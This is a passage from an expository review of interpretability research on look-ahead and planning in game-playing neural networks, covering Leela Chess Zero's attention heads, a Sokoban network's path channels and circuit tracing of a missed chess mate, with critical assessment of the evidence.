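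The untrained network is a fairly weak baseline. In the earlier work on Othello, simple facts about the move list were enough to predict much of the board, and simple facts about the position could similarly help predict moves here. A list of squares from which White could soon give check might be enough to predict the third move well over 15% of the time, because so many tactics end in checks. A fairer baseline would be a probe given such facts directly, or one trained on the small network that fails these puzzles.

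The filtering also helps, because every puzzle has one clearly best line and a fairly obvious reply, which leaves a single third move to predict. This is a sensible way to test for look-ahead, but the 92% doesn't measure how often Leela represents a later move in ordinary positions, where there may be many reasonable continuations.

### Which moves share a square

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to longer lines. He used the same version of Leela and largely the same puzzles, but divided them by a simple code. The code numbers the target squares in the order in which the moves first use them. In the knight puzzle, the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4, so its code is 112. If all three moves had landed on different squares, the code would be 123. (For the original puzzles, Cruz reports thresholds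 of 5% and 70% for the small network, where Jenner and colleagues report 10% and 50%.)

| Code | What happens | Effect of patching the third move's square | Role of L12H12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player continues elsewhere | Strong | Strong |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate | Weak |
| 122 | The player captures the piece that made the reply | Weak | No direct link from the third move to the first |
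| 111 | All three moves are on one square | Not separable from the first move | Weak; patching L11H10 and L11H13 has more effect |

In the 112 group of puzzles, patching L12H12 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 0.73 on average, the largest effect of any head in any of the four groups. No head had a strong effect in the 122 or 123 groups. The average effect Jenner and colleagues reported for L12H12 therefore comes mainly from one kind of tactic, which their filter made more common.

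Cruz describes which puzzle types L12H12 matters for, but why it matters only for those is not settled. One plausible reason is that a 112 puzzle begins with a move that seems to lose a piece, so the first square needs information from another square showing that the loss is worthwhile. In a 122 puzzle, the first piece survives the reply, so there may be less need to pass information directly between the squares.

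Within the 112 puzzles, L12H12 also matters considerably more when the third move gives mate than when it doesn't. In five-move puzzles that don't end in mate, a neighbouring head, L12H17, seems to contribute more. L12H12 therefore carries information from future moves to the current one mostly after a sacrifice, and most strongly when mate follows, so describing this as its general role is too broad.

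### The fifth and seventh moves

In a five-move puzzle, the player makes the first, third and fifth moves. Cruz patched the fifth move's target square and again found that the effect depended on which moves shared a square. The effect was strong for code 11223, moderate for 11234 and close to zero for 11233.

The order follows from the last three digits. In 11223 they are 223, meaning that the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved and the player's next move lands elsewhere, as in a 112 puzzle two moves earlier. In 11234, the last three moves all land on different squares, as in 123. In 11233, the player's last move captures the piece that has just replied, as in 122. The ranking for the fifth move therefore matches the ranking for the third.

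Head L12H12 partly follows the same pattern. In puzzles of the 11223 type, it carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square, and also to the third's. Cruz concludes that Leela processes the third, fifth and seventh moves with similar mechanisms, which respond to how the moves are related regardless of where they come in the line.

This evidence is among the more interesting in the area because a network that had memorised separate tricks would be unlikely to treat moves at different depths alike. But L12H12 seems to do something else entirely for code 12344, and code 12334 doesn't fit the rule either. Cruz also derived the rule from the same results he cites to support it, and some groups contain only slightly more than 50 puzzles. The rule would be more convincing if it held on new puzzles.

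The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. Cruz found only about 2,200 suitable puzzles, even after relaxing the filter to let the small network give the first move a probability of up to 20% and dropping the condition on the reply. Patching the seventh move's square had small effects that varied between codes. For code 1123456, where almost every move lands on a new square, a probe for the seventh move was only slightly more accurate than one trained on a random network. Cruz suggests that seven moves is about as far as Leela's look-ahead goes.

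### The missing reply

Patching the square of the opponent's reply has little effect in either study, even though a chess player who looks ahead has to consider that reply. In the 112 puzzles, the reply is on the same square as the first move, so patching can't separate the two. But patching the reply's square also has little effect when the two squares differ, as does patching the square of the fourth move in longer lines.

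Jenner and colleagues offer two explanations. The replies in these puzzles are mostly obvious, so the network may need little computation to find them. An intervention that hides the opponent's best reply also does not make the player's first move look worse, so that move's probability need not fall.

The choice of altered boards suggests another explanation, since patching misses any information that the original and altered boards share. In the knight puzzle, Black's forced capture on g6 is the same whether or not h6 is occupied. If the reply is often the same on both boards, patching would miss it even if Leela relied on it heavily.

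In puzzles with code 12345, Cruz's probes predicted the target squares of both players' moves with high accuracy, usually best around layer 13. The fourth move in the line, which is the opponent's, was harder to predict than the fifth, which is the player's. This is surprising if the network works through the line in order. A probe on the random network also did fairly well on the first two moves, so the second move is partly predictable without anything Leela has learned.

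By the four standards of explanation, researchers have decoded the player's third move and shown that the network uses it, but they have only decoded the opponent's reply. A fairer test of whether the network uses the reply would alter the board so that the best reply changes but the first and third moves stay the same.

### Two lines at once

Jenner and colleagues define look-ahead as representing future moves along a line of play and using them to choose the current move. They distinguish this from search, which also compares different lines, and they did not test whether Leela searches. In principle, a network could look ahead without comparing lines, by examining one promising line and playing some safe move if that line fails.

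Cruz tried to test whether Leela compares moves, using positions in which two first moves, A and B, are both likely. He required that Leela assign at least 30% probability to each first move and at least 70% to the reply and the third move in each line. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares, and he excluded lines ending in checkmate. These conditions reduced a database of just over 4 million puzzles to 609.

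He then patched one square at a time, using altered boards on which both first moves are bad. Patching the first move's square in line B made Leela more likely to choose A, which is expected because the probabilities of all moves add up to 1. Patching the *third* move's square in line B often had the same effect, which is more informative. Patching line A's squares likewise affected the choice of B.

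These results suggest that Leela represents later moves in both lines, and that each line's later moves affect whether Leela chooses that line's first move. They don't show that the middle layers compare the lines. The policy head scores A and B separately, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability even if the middle layers never compare the two. Cruz also found that L12H12 linked the third move to the first within each line and carried little information between the lines. Lin and colleagues later reported largely parallel pathways for candidate moves in a newer version of Leela, which is consistent with the lines being processed mostly separately.

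The sample is also small. The four groups with published patching results contain 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. The effects are smaller than in puzzles with one line of play.

### Why this is not a general search

A general search procedure would follow the same steps in any position, whatever the tactic. It would generate candidate moves, work out the board after each one, evaluate the results and pass the best evaluation back to the start. The experiments on Leela show only parts of this procedure, namely information about a later move, attention heads that help assess its consequences, and a route back to the first move. They do not show a representation of the whole board after the first two moves, or a value for the position at the end of a line.

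There is also some direct evidence against a reliable search, even a shallow one. Cruz made several positions by hand in which two first moves both lead to mate on the third move. Leela sometimes played neither, even in fairly simple positions, whereas a program that checked every line three moves deep would always find the mate. In these positions, L12H12 also linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other, a link that would serve no purpose in an orderly search. Cruz suggests that Leela's training may not have included such positions, but a general procedure should also work on unfamiliar ones.

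A sceptic could explain all the results as recognition of patterns that span several moves. In the knight puzzle, Leela might have learned that a knight check on g6 is strong when the king is on h8, the queen covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It could also have learned that the check fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the rook, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network with these rules would also need information about h4, so patching that square would disrupt it, and a probe might well recover the rook move.

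Patching and probing a single square can't rule out the possibility that Leela learned separate patterns, because look-ahead and separate patterns would both require the same information. The results for attention heads are harder to explain with separate patterns. The same rook heads matter for rook moves to many different squares, and L12H12 plays its role in thousands of puzzles with different pieces and tactics. If Leela had learned a separate rule for each arrangement, those rules would not have to share components in this way.

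But pattern recognition can be general too. A rule might cover only one arrangement of pieces, any rook reaching an open file beside a trapped king, or even any forcing line that ends in mate. The more general the rule, the less it differs from look-ahead. L12H12's bias towards sacrifices and mates suggests that Leela falls between these extremes, with machinery that many tactics share but that still depends on the kind of tactic. Cruz leaves open whether the behaviour is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching".

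To help separate the two, researchers could remove from the training data every position in which a bishop blocks a mate by dropping back, while keeping positions in which bishops block ordinary checks. A network that had learned the exceptions one at a time would then sacrifice the knight even with a black bishop on d2, but one that computed Black's possible replies after the rook reached h4 might find the bishop's move.

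How the network evaluates the end of a line remains unknown. In the knight puzzle, the experiments locate the relevant information at h4 and identify a route to g6, but they don't show how the network determines that the rook's check is mate. That would require tracing the individual quantities that the rook heads carry to and from h4, and how the layers between attention steps combine them.

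## Planning inside a network that plays Sokoban

The experiments on Leela identified parts of a look-ahead mechanism but did not show how they work together. Researchers have come much closer to fully explaining a network that plays Sokoban.

A Sokoban player can only push a box, by walking into it, so a box in a corner that isn't a target is stuck. Each level in these studies has four boxes, four targets and an 8 × 8 playing area.

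Taufeeque and colleagues trained the recurrent network on 900,000 levels for 2 billion steps. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. They did not give it a description of how boxes move. On held-out levels, it solves 99.3% of the standard set, 76.6% of the medium set and 42.8% of the hard set.

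The network runs its three layers three times before each move, which gives it nine layers of sequential computation. It can also continue computation from earlier moves, whereas Leela starts over with every position.

### What extra time does

Researchers can give the network more time before its first move by repeatedly showing it the starting board and ignoring the moves it chooses. They call each repeat a "thinking step". Six thinking steps raise the solve rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard ones. On levels that the network solves only with this extra time, running it without the thinking steps leads it to put its first box on a target about four steps too early.

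In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own network with the same architecture and designed levels to test how it uses the time. In each level, a box sits beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a quick point but blocks the corridor.

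With a corridor of 2 squares, the network solved at least half of these levels without extra thinking steps. With corridors of 6, 10 and 14 squares, it needed one, two and three steps respectively to do so. This suggests that information has to travel along the corridor before the network chooses a different first push, because the length shouldn't matter if the network just had a rule against blocking corridors.

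### Reading and editing the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if any. The predicted directions form a plan that a person can draw as arrows on the board. The probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. (Many of those 50 steps are walking, so the plan contains far fewer than 50 pushes.)

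About half of the edits along this probe's directions failed, in some cases because they required pushes that would have made the level unsolvable. The researchers therefore tried all three alternative directions for each box and counted the box as a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end. The success rate rose from 49.3% to 82.5%, although three attempts are more likely to succeed than one. The equivalent figure for the player's direction of movement was only 20.7%.

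Bush and colleagues used even simpler probes, which read just 32 numbers at one square. These did far better than probes trained on the raw board, and they barely improved when they also read the eight surrounding squares. Each square's part of the plan therefore seems to be stored at that square.

They then tried to make the network take a longer route than it normally would. As in the Othello experiments, they edited the activations by adding directions from a probe. They added the "never" direction on the squares of the short route, and the direction of the desired first move at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the network solved the whole level by the long route.

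| Layer edited | Player takes long route | Same, random directions | Box takes long route | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe directions clearly worked better than random ones. But random edits still succeeded in about 30% of cases in most columns, so part of the effect may come from any disturbance to the short route. The results for random directions also varied widely from one set to another.

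A further test is more convincing because it improved the network's play. On 200 levels with blockable corridors, the network solved none without extra time. It solved levels it had previously failed when the direction that represents stepping into the corridor, or the one for pushing the near box out of the way, was added to its activations. These edits supplied part of the plan that the network would otherwise have needed more time to compute.

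### Pacing

The network sometimes walks the player in a loop without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that training favoured this "pacing" because it gives the network time to improve its plan before an irreversible push.

The network made 13,702 loops on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. Another test replaced a loop, just as the network was about to begin it, with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the player then followed the same path as it had without the replacement for 30 steps or more. The loops therefore seem to help the network more by giving it time to compute than by moving the player.

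The researchers also retrained the network with an option to stand still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the network stood still, but the total number of steps spent looping or standing still stayed roughly constant. This result is expected if most loops are a way of waiting.

The plan improved faster during loops, with the probe's F1 score rising by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60 at similar times outside loops. This is weaker evidence, because plans at the start of a loop were worse (an F1 of 51 compared with 68) and had more room to improve. Some loops are probably accidents. A probe for whether the player was in a loop did poorly, so the network may not represent loops explicitly.

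### Where the plan starts

Bush and colleagues drew the probe's predictions after each pass through the layers, which let them watch plans form. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and several often grew at once. When two boxes had routes to the same target, one route later moved to another target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, a new route formed around it. Plans changed less reliably when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, and in some levels the old route stayed.

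The network even formed routes on boards with no player, where no move was possible. This is hard to explain if the arrows only reflect the player's next few moves. On some of these boards, though, the plan later disappeared, and the researchers don't know why.

These examples come mostly from levels the researchers built by hand to make the plans easy to see. The examples suggest that the network searches from both ends, but they don't show which weights carry out the search.

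### One map for each direction

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* traces the process through the weights of the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained. The network has three layers with 32 channels each, and each channel is a map with one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand.

| What the channel represents | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future box pushes in one direction | 20 |
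| Future player moves in one direction | 10 |
| Future moves in several directions | 29 |
| The next move | 8 |
| Targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No clear pattern | 21 |

They call the first three groups path channels. In a "box right" channel, a strong value on a square means a box on that square will be pushed right. Some channels use negative values for this, and many are shifted by a square or so relative to the board. Reading them doesn't require a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the same network, but the autoencoder units for the next action were less accurate than the best single channels.

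Some path channels hold moves for roughly the next 10 steps, and others hold moves further ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. It stores the later push in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one once the earlier push is over.

The researchers tested the labels by erasing what chosen channels had stored from the previous pass, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just because there are more path channels.

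Directly editing the box channels changed the network's move as intended in 86.3% of cases. That is only slightly better than the 82.5% for the earlier box probe, and the margins of error overlap. The improvement was much larger for the player's moves, from 20.7% to 53.2%.

The last steps are simpler. Channels for the player's path copy the planned box pushes, shifted to the square where the player must stand. Four channels then pick out the move planned at the player's current square, and four more spread that signal across the board for the output layers to use. Editing either group of four changed the move in about 99% of cases. After the move, the new position of the player or box cancels the part of the plan just carried out.

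### How a path grows by one square

A kernel is the small grid of weights that a convolution applies around every square. The kernels between path channels contain a simple fact about Sokoban, that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. Leaving out turns and the nonlinear parts of the layer, the update for a "box right" channel along one row is roughly

R′(x) = R(x) + aR(x − 1) + bR(x + 1) + e(x)

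where x counts squares from the left. The term with a extends a path forwards, because a box pushed right from square x − 1 arrives at x and could be pushed right again. The term with b extends a path backwards, since a box that must be pushed right from x + 1 could have arrived from x. The last term, e(x), comes from the visible board. It starts paths beside boxes and targets, and it is negative at walls and other places where a path should stop.

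Other kernels handle turns by passing a value from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so a path usually continues straight until something blocks it.

The real layer is more complicated. It computes four such sums for each channel, called **i**, **j**, **f** and **o**, squashes them with nonlinear functions and combines them as

**c** = **f** ⊙ **c**′ + **i** ⊙ **j**

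**h** = **o** ⊙ tanh(**c**)

where **h** holds the 32 channels, **c** is a second memory, **c**′ is its previous value and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The researchers mostly ignored **c**′ and **f**, because replacing **f** with its average cut performance by only 2.7%. Replacing **c**′ with its average cut it by 21.3%, however, which seems too much to dismiss.

### A small grid by hand

In this example, a block of floor has columns A to D and rows 1 to 4, numbered from the top. A box stands on A1 and its target is D4. There are walls to the right of column D and below row 4, but the player can walk freely above and to the left of the block. Two routes need six pushes and only one turn. One goes right three times and then down three times, and the other goes down first and then right.

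In a simplified version of the mechanism, one route starts at the box and the other at the target, and each update extends both by one square. An arrow after a square shows the direction a box there would be pushed.

| Update | Added from the box | Added from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A1 →, A1 ↓ | C4 →, D3 ↓ |
| 1 | B1 →, A2 ↓ | B4 →, D2 ↓ |
| 2 | C1 →, A3 ↓ | A4 →, D1 ↓ |

After two updates, both routes are complete. The upper route runs right from A1, B1 and C1, then down from D1, D2 and D3. The lower route runs down from A1, A2 and A3, then right from A4, B4 and C4. Building the routes only from the box would have taken five updates.

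The network must still choose between → and ↓ on A1. In the real network, short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square through negative weights, and each reinforces itself through positive weights. Suppose the values on A1 start at 0.5 for → and 0.6 for ↓. In each round, each value changes by its own value minus the other's, staying between 0 and 1.

| Round | A1 → | A1 ↓ |
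|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Pushing down began with a small lead and is now the clear choice. The upper route then loses its support from the box's square and weakens.

The kernels that extend good paths also remove bad ones. Suppose a wall on A3 blocks the lower route. The wall puts a value of −1 in the "box down" channel on A3. If the backward kernel passes on half of any value, A2 receives −0.5 and A1 receives −0.25. The value for ↓ on A1 falls from 0.6 to 0.35, which is below the 0.5 for →, so the upper route wins.

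The numbers here are invented, but researchers have tested both processes in the network. On a level with two equally good routes, one normally suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

To test how the network removes bad paths, the researchers changed negative values at walls to positive ones. On one large level, the network then planned a route through a wall. Across 512 levels, they looked for moments when a planned push lost more than half its strength beside a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also come from competition between directions.

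### Whether this is search

Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this. They couldn't find a value that the network assigned to each plan, and the number of thinking steps it needed for a level had little relation to how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it.

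The later analysis weakens that conclusion, because it found competing routes and a way of choosing between them. To test whether the strength of a route measures how good it is, the researchers placed two partly finished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares from completion, but it chose the shorter one when the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two.

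The network therefore seems to favour the route that connects first and most strongly, whatever its length. It usually picks short routes because they connect in fewer updates. This is a sensible heuristic, but it differs from estimating each route's reward and comparing the results.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* presents the network as proof that "mesa-optimizers" exist, which are trained systems that pursue a goal through their own internal reasoning. Whether the network qualifies depends largely on how much the definition requires it to evaluate its plans. There is good evidence that the network has competing plans, but the values attached to them are crude.

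### Predictions and gaps

The researchers also used this account to improve the network's performance on large boards. The network fails on some boards much larger than those it trained on because values in the path channels fade as a path gets longer. The researchers multiplied the kernels that maintain and extend paths by 1.2. The network then solved a zigzag level at sizes up to 25 × 25, compared with 15 × 15 before, and another level at 40 × 40, compared with 20 × 20 before. (The original output layers accept only 10 × 10 boards, so a small probe chose the moves.) Multiplying by 1.4 could make the values chaotic and trap the plan in a loop.

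This comes close to the fourth standard, since an explanation of a failure led to a change that fixed it. But the account can't yet predict the network's choices in general. The researchers list two kinds of behaviour that they can't explain:

- The player sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first. The account doesn't say when the network will switch.
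- Moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can alter the chosen plan, even when the change shouldn't matter.

The explanation of the mechanism also has gaps. The 21 unlabelled channels make up more than a fifth of the total. The clean pattern of extending by one square appears when the researchers average many kernels, but most of the individual "box down" kernels they show don't match it exactly, and many are shifted or include an extra square or two. The averages probably capture the main process, but the differences between kernels might explain some of the network's odd choices.

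Four other networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. It is less clear how far the account applies to other designs. A probe could read future box pushes from a non-recurrent network with an F1 score of 84.5, but nobody has shown that this network builds its plan in the same way.

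### Why the account goes deeper than those for chess and Go

The Sokoban network has about 1% as many parameters as Leela and 3% as many as the largest Leela Zero network, and about 60% of its parameters are in the output layers. One person can look through its 96 channels by hand, whereas Leela Zero's 40 blocks output 10,240 channels. Each of Leela's layers has its own weights, but the Sokoban network uses the same three layers repeatedly, so explaining a kernel once explains what it does on every pass.

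Every channel in the Sokoban network is a map of the board, and a kernel mostly moves information between neighbouring squares, so a weight that shifts a value one square to the right has an obvious meaning. In Leela Chess Zero, attention can connect any two squares, and the connection changes with the position. Having channels that map the board isn't enough by itself to make a network easy to explain. The channels of Leela Zero, which plays Go, are also maps of the board, and researchers have only partly explained how it computes its ladder channel.

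Walls and targets don't move, so a few arrows can describe most of a Sokoban solution. The researchers could compare those arrows with the network's channels and see what was missing. A line of chess moves is harder to draw because captures remove pieces and each move changes what the other pieces can do. Finding information about a rook on h4 in a chess network doesn't show what the network represents about the rest of the future board.

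Sokoban has no opponent, so a route stays available unless the player changes something, and the network needs only one sequence of moves that works. In chess, a move has to be good against every reply. The competition between routes in the Sokoban network includes no step for finding an opponent's best reply, so even a complete account of it would not explain how a network does this in chess.

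## Tracing one chess move through the whole network

Researchers inspected the Sokoban network's components by hand, but a chess network has too many for that, and many of them take part in several computations at once. Lin and colleagues split a version of Leela into a very large number of simpler parts and traced which ones led to a particular move. Earlier dictionaries of such parts for chess networks left out most of the computation. Monroe and colleagues, for example, covered only the MLPs of two layers, partly to save computing power. Lin and colleagues covered the MLPs and attention of all 15 layers, and they believe they were the first to do this for a transformer.

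Their network, BT4, is larger than the version Jenner and colleagues studied. It keeps 1,024 numbers for each square instead of 768 and has 32 attention heads per layer instead of 24. Without search, it solves 99.6% of Lichess puzzles with a mate in one, 89.0% with a mate in three and 70.7% with a mate in five.

### Simpler parts for each layer

Many of an MLP's neurons are active at once, so it is hard to tell what each one contributes. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a transcoder as a stand-in for each MLP. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) had used the same approach to trace computations in language models. On each square, each of BT4's transcoders turns the 1,024 numbers its MLP receives into 16,384 scores, one for each feature, and keeps the 30 largest. Because a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, researchers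 can investigate what made a feature active.

Attention needs a different stand-in. Jenner and colleagues could label only 78 of the 360 heads in their version of Leela, and one likely reason is that heads share their work. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, found that about a quarter of the attention units they extracted from a language model were spread over several heads. Their method, low-rank sparse attention or "Lorsa", replaces a layer's heads with thousands of much simpler ones. Each of these decides where to attend in the usual way but passes on a single number from each square:

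A = softmax((XW_Q)(XW_K)ᵀ / √d)

vⱼ = **w**_V · **x**ⱼ

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

X holds the activations of all 64 squares, **x**ⱼ holds those of square j, and d is the length of the query and key vectors that the head compares to decide where to attend. Aᵢⱼ is the weight that square i gives to square j, and vⱼ is the number passed on from square j. The result, zᵢ, scales one fixed output vector **w**_O, so each Lorsa feature can write in only one direction, which is what "low-rank" refers to. On each square, only the 30 features with the largest values stay active.

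Suppose a Lorsa feature on h7 gives weights of 0.6 to d3, 0.3 to g7 and 0.1 to h7 itself, and the numbers from those squares are 5, 1 and 0. The feature's value on h7 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.3, of which 3.0 comes from d3. Researchers can therefore see that the feature is active on h7 and that the information came mostly from d3.

Lorsa features are not fully independent. In the original design, groups of them share the weights that determine where to attend, because performance dropped when each feature had its own small set. He et al. also report that most of their Lorsa heads were never active, and that the method can't detect a function that several layers carry out together.

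Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of stand-in on 800 million squares from Lichess games, equivalent to 12.5 million boards. Each of BT4's 15 layers has 16,384 transcoder features and 16,384 Lorsa features, for a total of 491,520. In any one position, 57,600 features are active (30 per square × 64 squares × 2 kinds of stand-in × 15 layers), counting a feature once for every square where it appears.

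### Checking what the features mean

To interpret a feature, Lin and colleagues looked at the squares where it was most active. For each of 21 features, they also wrote a rule stating where it should be active and compared that with where it was active, counting a feature as active above 10% of its maximum. Precision is the share of active squares that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule that are active.

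| Where the feature should be active | Kind | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own pawns | Transcoder | 100% | 100% |
| Squares that the player's bishop can reach | Lorsa | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Squares that an enemy rook covers along its rank | Lorsa | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| The player's queen when queens can be exchanged | Transcoder | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Squares where the player's queen or rook could give check | Transcoder | 64.5% | 75.2% |
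| Squares where an enemy queen threatens mate in one | Transcoder | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| The starting square of the network's preferred move | Transcoder | 88.0% | 1.7% |

Piece detectors in the first layer match their rules perfectly, but for most of the transcoder's tactical features, between a quarter and a third of the squares where the feature is active don't fit its rule. Lin and colleagues think some of these cases are weak, irrelevant activations that still pass the 10% threshold. Recall is also low, which they attribute to feature splitting, where each feature covers only part of what its rule describes.

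The precision figures would mean more with a baseline. One Lorsa feature scores 100% for being active on squares of the same colour as the player's king, but half the board satisfies that rule. Another scores 98.3%, but its rule probably covers many squares too, because it allows an enemy rook or queen two moves to reach the square and up to two pieces in its way. The labels can also be more specific than the rules. Lin and colleagues call the feature in the fifth row of the table a "checkmate target", although its rule tests only for check.

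Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, also scored features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations looked. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and single MLP neurons 2.05. The players didn't know which kind they were scoring, and they saw the Lorsa features without the squares the information came from, which probably lowered the Lorsa average. The paper doesn't report how many features they scored.

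Work on language models suggests that the gap between 4.15 and 2.05 may depend on which activations people look at. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but clearly less interpretable over their full range. They also found that many transcoder features closely match a single neuron. In late layers, these matching features account for over half of all feature activations, and the remaining features vary much more between training runs. Nobody has checked whether this is true of BT4. If it is, retraining the transcoders might not reproduce some of the features in a pathway.

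### From features to a pathway

A pathway, in Lin and colleagues' sense, is a graph of the features that led to a chosen move. They build it by changing one feature at a time in BT4 itself. If a feature has value a and output vector **w**, it adds a**w** to the residual stream, and the edit is

**h̃** = **h** + αa**w**

Setting α = −1 removes the feature's contribution, while α = −2 subtracts it twice, leaving its negative. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

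1. Remove each active feature in turn and record how much the probability of the chosen move changes.
2. Keep the 200 features with the largest effect.
3. For each pair of these in different places in the network, remove the earlier one and measure the change in the later one, as a share of its original value. Draw a link if the change exceeds 10%.
4. Group features with related meanings by hand.

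Several of these steps come from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which studied language models. Its method holds the attention weights fixed, so its graphs show what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. Lin and colleagues' method lets attention respond to each edit and measures every effect on BT4 itself, not on an imitation of it. However, each measured effect combines all routes between two features, so a link from layer 1 to layer 13 may run entirely through features in between.

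Removing features one at a time also misses redundant features. If either of two features is enough to represent that a bishop guards h7, removing only one changes little, and both may fall outside the top 200.

### A missed mate in one

In the main example, White can mate at once by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen (Qxh7+). White's bishop on d3 guards h7, so the king can't take the queen. Black's rook on f7 would defend h7 along the rank, but Black's knight on g7 blocks it.

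BT4 gives the mate a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for fxg7+, which takes the knight with a pawn, and 26.1% for Qxd7. This miss is unusual, since the network solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles. Lin and colleagues tested their explanation with several edits.

| Change | Probability of Qxh7+ | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | – |
| Cut the attention from d3 to h7 in three bishop features | 23.4% | −0.28 |
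| Subtract those three features twice (α = −2) | 0.7% | −4.05 |
| Mark h7 as covered by the enemy rook | 9.3% | −1.37 |
| Remove the "own pawn" feature on g2 | 90.6% | +3.17 |
| Take the g2 pawn off the board | 91.7% | +3.31 |

**The bishop.** Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, are active on h7 and take information from d3. Their output vectors are very similar, with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. Cutting their attention from d3 to h7 lowered the probability of the mate by about a fifth, which shows that BT4 uses this route but also has others.

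The much larger fall, to 0.7%, doesn't measure how much BT4 relies on the three features, because an edit with α = −2 removes the bishop's support and also adds its opposite. Lin and colleagues justify the stronger edit by pointing out that similar features in other layers can make up for a missing one. They also show that, for single features, the effect on a move's probability is close to proportional to α between −2 and 2. They don't report the effect of simply removing all three features together, or of subtracting three unrelated features of the same size. Without those comparisons, the 23.4% figure is more informative.

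A Lorsa feature in the first layer marks squares that an enemy rook covers along its rank. In this position it is active on g7 but not on h7, which is correct because the knight blocks the rook. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature's value from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%.

This test is the most convincing because the edit has a definite chess meaning and the move changed as that meaning implies. Two later features on h7 dropped to zero, one for a knight blocking a rook's protection and one for queen checks supported along a diagonal. But the late feature labelled "checkmate target" fell by only 31.5%, so the network still partly treated h7 as a good square for the queen. Comparing the edit with a real board on which the rook does defend h7 would help.

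The feature's inactivity on h7 is weak evidence by itself, because the feature has a recall of 23.8% and so is inactive on most squares that a rook covers. The feature for the blocking knight is better evidence that BT4 registers the block.

Removing the "own pawn" feature on g2 raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%, almost the same as taking the pawn off the board. Both changes also reduced the other two moves to around 1% or less. The network seems to get nearly all its information about this pawn from that one feature, although the pawn is also in the raw input.

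Why a pawn on g2 should make BT4 hesitate over a mate is harder to explain. Lin and colleagues propose that the pawn makes White's queen and king look safe, which biases the network towards a cautious move. They traced two steps of this account:

- Removing the pawn feature lowers a "queen exchange" feature on h3, where White's queen stands, by 37%. Subtracting the queen exchange feature twice raises Qxh7+ by 3.6 percentage points.
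- Removing the pawn feature also shifts a feature for distant rook and queen checks from g2 to g7. Copying that feature to g7 on the original board lowers fxg7+ by 3.2 points.

These effects are in the expected direction but far too small to explain the effect of removing the pawn feature, which raises Qxh7+ by about 62 points and lowers fxg7+ by about 35. Neither step accounts for even a tenth of that change. Subtracting the queen exchange feature also made Qxd7 slightly more likely, whereas removing the pawn feature almost eliminated it. Lin and colleagues say the results establish a causal chain, but they have not identified most of it.

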